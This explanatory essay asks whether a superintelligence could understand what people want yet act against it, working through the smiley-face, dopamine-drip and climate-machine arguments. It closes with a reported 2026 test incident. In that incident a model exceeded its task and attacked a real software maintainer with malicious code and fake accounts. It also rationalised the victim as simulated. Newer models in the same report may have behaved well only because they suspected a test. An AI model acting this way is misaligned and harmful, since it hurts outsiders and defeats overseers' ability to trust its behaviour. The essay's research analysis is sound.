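Even a superintelligence with no interest in morality would have to understand people, since it could hardly outwit them otherwise. Yet in many stories about dangerous AI, the machine seems to misunderstand a simple request. For example, someone asks it to make people happy, and it does something that would horrify them. Critics call this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". It is also called the "singularity paradox", meaning that people fear superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense.

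If the critics are right, the machine in these stories is impossible because it would have to understand the world much better than people do but understand sentences much worse. This objection doesn't depend on any claim about morality.

### Smiling faces

In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed giving superintelligent machines a built-in ability to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and making that happiness their goal. Yudkowsky considered the case where the recogniser is a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. The network might also classify a tiny drawing of a smiley face as a smile, and a superintelligence designed to produce as many smiles as possible might then fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys.

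Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that this story contradicts itself because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

In Yudkowsky's example, the recogniser determines what counts as success, while the rest of the machine learns about the world and makes plans. The charge would be fair if a single part did both jobs. Because the jobs are separate, the planning part can distinguish a molecular smiley from a happy person and also predict that the recogniser will give the smiley the highest score.

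Training might not reveal the problem. Suppose that developers show the network 1,000 photographs of smiling people and 1,000 of frowning people. The rules "a mouth that curves upwards" and "a happy person" both sort all 2,000 correctly, so the photographs don't favour either rule. The rules classify molecular smileys differently, but nobody has photographed any. A machine designed to produce a very large number of smiles will find this difference, because each smiley takes so little matter. If each weighs $10^{-20}$ kilograms, the matter in one 70-kilogram person is enough for $7 \times 10^{21}$ of them.

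Hibbard had another answer, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*. He argued that by the time people can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build recognisers that are more accurate than humans and "will certainly not be fooled" by smileys. This may be a good forecast of how well engineers will do their work, but relying on it means giving up the claim that the story contradicts itself. Yudkowsky later replied that even a perfect recogniser wouldn't help much, since the machine would then fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as it could make. Hibbard had told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he had already moved beyond the idea of built-in recognition.

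### The dopamine drip

The psychologist Gary Marcus suggested in the New Yorker that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argues that this machine and others like it are "logically incoherent". If a person proposed to rewire everybody's brain so that we were happiest sitting in bottles, Loosemore writes, we would question that person's sanity, yet some researchers call an imaginary AI superintelligent when it proposes the same thing.

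His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence knows that it is fallible. It knows that many of its concepts are vague, that new information can overturn what it believes, and that it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything.
2. Its programmers tell it that the drip plan is the result of an error, and the evidence for this is overwhelming.
3. It carries out the plan anyway, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "doctrine of logical infallibility".
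4. It therefore combines two thoughts, which Loosemore spells out in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the paper: "I know I am fallible" and "I must behave as if I am infallible".
5. No coherent, intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction, so no superintelligence would behave like this.

In a longer version of the paper, Loosemore adds that such a failure would happen more than once. A machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence ever since it was built, and could never have become superintelligent. As an invented example, if a machine ignores decisive evidence on 1 per cent of problems, its chance of getting through 1,000 problems without doing so is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000.

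### A mistake in the goal

The argument depends on its third step, which assumes that a machine would ignore the protests only if it thought it couldn't be wrong. But the machine might fully agree with the programmers that they made a mistake when they wrote its goal and that the drip isn't what they wanted. Neither point shows that the machine itself has made a mistake.

Suppose a machine can either put everyone on a dopamine drip or leave them free. The drip produces 100 units of dopamine but has a value of −100 by the standard people had in mind. Leaving people free produces 20 units of dopamine and has a value of 60. A machine whose goal is to maximize dopamine chooses the drip because 100 is more than 20. It may be 99.9 per cent sure that its programmers meant something else, but that doesn't affect its choice.

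Now suppose that another machine has the goal of doing whatever its programmers meant, and that it thinks there is a probability $p$ that they meant dopamine. It compares

$$\text{drip: } 100p - 100(1-p) = 200p - 100 \qquad\qquad \text{freedom: } 20p + 60(1-p) = 60 - 40p$$

and chooses the drip only if $p$ is more than two thirds. The protests would bring $p$ close to zero, so it would leave everyone free. If it went ahead with the drip anyway, Loosemore's criticism would be right, because it would be ignoring evidence about the very thing it was trying to achieve.

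Both machines can be equally good at predicting and planning, and both can allow for the possibility that they are wrong. The dopamine machine might try the drip on a few people first in case it had the dose wrong, but its goal gives it no reason to check what anyone meant. Loosemore has therefore shown that a superintelligence trying to give people what they want is unlikely to misread them badly, but he hasn't shown that a superintelligence would have that goal.

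His point about a lifetime of errors has the same limit. It applies to a machine that can't learn from evidence, which will fail everywhere, but a machine can have an unfortunate goal without ignoring any evidence. Similarly, when the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer design a weight-loss diet for him, it correctly solved the problem he gave it and prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar.

A reader of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objected in the comments that if programmers write a definition of benevolence and call it B001, the machine will maximise B001, even if it realises that people mean something else by "benevolence". Loosemore replied that he was using the word in its ordinary sense. But the machine needn't believe that the dopamine drip is benevolent in that sense; it may think that the drip is cruel and that cruelty scores very well on B001.

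### Asking permission first

Loosemore also suggests a safeguard: part of the machine's program could compare each plan with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thinks such checks are a good idea but worries that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks how a machine could do that if it has to consult its programmers before acting.

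The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. The machine can't begin with the rewiring if it needs permission to act, but it can if it merely earns a point for each approval. Loosemore considers it trivial to choose the safer design, but the programmers would still have to define permission, including whether it counts if the machine got it by flattery or by leaving out an awkward fact. His safeguard may well be worth building, but showing that a safe machine is possible doesn't show that the idea of an unsafe one is incoherent.

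He thinks his opponents go wrong because they imagine only AIs that store their knowledge and goals as explicit statements and reason from them by logic. He prefers what he calls "swarm relaxation", where many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Such a machine's idea of happiness might consist of a hundred associations, such as that happy people smile, make their own choices and don't beg you to stop. The drip would fit a few of these and conflict with the rest, so the machine would reject it.

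This is a better argument than the charge of contradiction because it explains how a machine could acquire a sensible goal. Loosemore says that about seven billion minds of this kind, human beings, already exist. But people are also good evidence that understanding others doesn't ensure respect for their wishes, since a successful fraudster knows what his victims want and cheats them anyway.

### The machine that fixes the climate

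The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made the charge to a much larger audience in Toronto in June 2023, when she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). Mitchell discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of carbon emissions. She called it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than humans in all respects but lack the common sense to understand why we made the request.

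She is right that these two descriptions conflict. Working out what someone means is a cognitive task, so a machine that surpasses us at all cognitive tasks can't be worse than us at that one. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" would allow a few exceptions, but this would be a major one, since a machine that can't interpret a request will also be bad at negotiating, deceiving people and predicting their reactions. The climate machine, however, could understand that we want a cooler planet so that we can go on living on it, and still care only about the amount of carbon in the air.

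Mitchell had already made a similar argument against Russell in a podcast debate, saying that it would be an error to call a machine's intelligence superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on that debate, suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to influence the future in the service of many different goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to friendly or helpful. If so, they could agree about how dangerous a machine was and disagree only about whether to call it intelligent.

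This explains part of the disagreement, but Mitchell also argues, in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, that human intelligence is deeply bound up with our goals, values and social surroundings. She knows of nothing in psychology or neuroscience that suggests a pure intelligence could exist without them and be given a goal later. She thinks it more likely that an intelligent machine's goals would have to develop, as ours do, through a social and cultural upbringing.

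Mitchell may be right about this, but the climate machine would still be possible. Children who grow up in a culture understand its values and sometimes reject them. If nobody can simply insert a goal, developers would also have less control over which goals a machine developed.

### Learning what people mean before it is too late

An AI could understand what people want without wanting to do it. Its understanding may still help developers to make it want to, though how much it helps depends partly on timing. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss a proposal to program an AI to want what we want before it improves itself beyond our control. They think this would be difficult because human values are complex and hard to specify.

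Giving an AI the goal its programmers intend would be hardest if its intelligence grew very quickly. They would have to write the goal while the AI was still too simple to understand what they meant. Once it was superintelligent, it could tell them what they should have written, but it would already be acting on the goal they had given it. They could instruct it to want what they want once it was clever enough to understand what that is, but they would have to write that instruction, too, for a machine that didn't yet understand it.

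Neural networks have so far learned more gradually than this. A language model learns fairly well what words such as "helpful" and "harmful" mean long before it surpasses people at everything, so developers can pause its training at that stage and use what it has learned. For example, they might ask people to mark 5,000 of its answers as helpful or unhelpful, then train it to give more of the helpful kind. They don't have to define helpfulness, because the model already has a concept close to the markers' own. The network in Yudkowsky's example, by contrast, would have had only labelled pictures of faces to learn from.

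On this view, the critics' charge is only partly right. A machine's understanding of what people want doesn't automatically guide its behaviour, but developers can try to train the machine to act on it. This training can still go wrong if, say, 250 of the 5,000 answers contain flattering falsehoods that the markers miss. The goal "say what the markers will like" would then fit all 5,000 marks, while "be helpful" would fit only 4,750. A model that understood both goals perfectly could still learn the worse one. Further training, or the machine's own later reflection, might also change a goal that was right at first.

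### Three ways for a machine to go wrong

The climate machine could end up doing what nobody wanted for any of these reasons:

- **Ignorance.** It doesn't know that people want to survive the solution.
- **Indifference.** It knows this, but cares only about reducing carbon.
- **A goal fixed too early.** In training, it learned to care about reducing carbon at a stage when it couldn't distinguish this from what its trainers wanted. It understood the difference later, when its goal was already settled.

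Mitchell describes a real case in which a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backwards. It failed out of ignorance, since it had no concept of furniture or of what its owner wanted.

If a system's goal is fixed before it understands what people want, the system starts out ignorant of their wishes and ends up indifferent to them. This differs from simple ignorance or indifference because it explains how well-meaning developers could produce an indifferent machine by accident. It also needs a different remedy, since more information would cure ignorance but wouldn't correct a wrong goal once it was fixed. Developers would have to catch the mistake during training.

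Which faults a superintelligence could have depends on which abilities its intelligence includes. The table applies to a machine with a broad range of abilities, since one that was superhuman only at chess might know nothing about people.

| | Narrow content (skill at reaching goals) | Broad content (also judging goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what people want | Only about details and unsettled questions | Only about details and unsettled questions |
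| Indifference to it | Possible | Possible if judging goals well doesn't require acting on the judgement |
| A goal fixed too early | Possible | Possible on the same condition; otherwise it would have given the goal up |

Under either definition, a superintelligence would still not know some of what people want, because people often haven't decided. Nobody knows whether people in 2200 will want to live for 500 years, and there may not be an answer yet. But a superintelligence could see that we don't want to die for the sake of the climate without settling that question. Under a narrow definition, the machine in these stories is most plausibly indifferent to what we want rather than ignorant of it, and being indifferent doesn't make it less intelligent.

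Under a broad definition, the answer depends on how moral knowledge affects motivation. A superintelligence that was wise in its conduct as well as its opinions would care about people, but it might still refuse to give them what they asked for. If a government told it to starve a neighbouring country, it could understand the order perfectly and disobey. So doing what people don't want isn't always a sign of misreading them, or of any other fault.

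### A test of understanding and behaviour

Today's AI models fall short of the usual definitions of superintelligence, but researchers can use them to check whether an AI can understand what people want and still act against it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, could break into a simulated computer network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. This was the most serious case, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real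 people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

During the attack, the model described its targets as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise, so it seems not to have known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack in a simulation. On long tasks, software regularly condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then relies on. The researchers stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code and made up to 16 additions to its summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

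With about four additions giving facts about the victim, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet its attack rate didn't fall, and it attacked in every observed run even with all 16 additions. Also adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs out of 25.

In many runs, the knowledge that an attack would do harm seems to have played no part in the decision, which complicates the obvious interpretation that the model knew and didn't care. When the researchers ran the same experiment on other models, most of them also attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that it would do harm. Among the runs with an attack, the share in which a model's written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. Similarly, a driver may say in a survey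 that texting at the wheel is dangerous and then do it on the way home without thinking about the danger.

Mythos 5 also often argued itself into the convenient belief that the maintainer wasn't a real person. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file, so finding it shouldn't change the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably driven by the aim of finishing the task.

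Motivated reasoning is hard to classify as either ignorance or indifference, because the goal helps to produce the ignorance. Anthropic reports a similar mixture in separate incidents with its models. It found "biased reasoning", in which a model disregarded or misinterpreted evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

One such case is enough to refute the claim that any system able to recognise a harm will avoid it. It also counts against Loosemore's prediction that a machine with a serious inconsistency in its thinking would break down or repair itself, because Mythos 5 gave one judgement when asked, acted on another, and kept working quite competently. Loosemore might answer that his prediction was about machines that reason by explicit logic, but Mythos 5 is a neural network, which is closer to the design he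 expected to be stable.

The case is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A more capable mind might be more consistent, although Mythos 5 gave invalid arguments more often than Anthropic's less capable models did. The researchers suspect the behaviour arose because training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, which would be an example of a goal fixed too early, but they had no access to the details of that training.

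Newer models may be better. In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, and another newer model, Opus 5.5, in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models had come to care more about avoiding harm or had only become better at recognising when to behave well.
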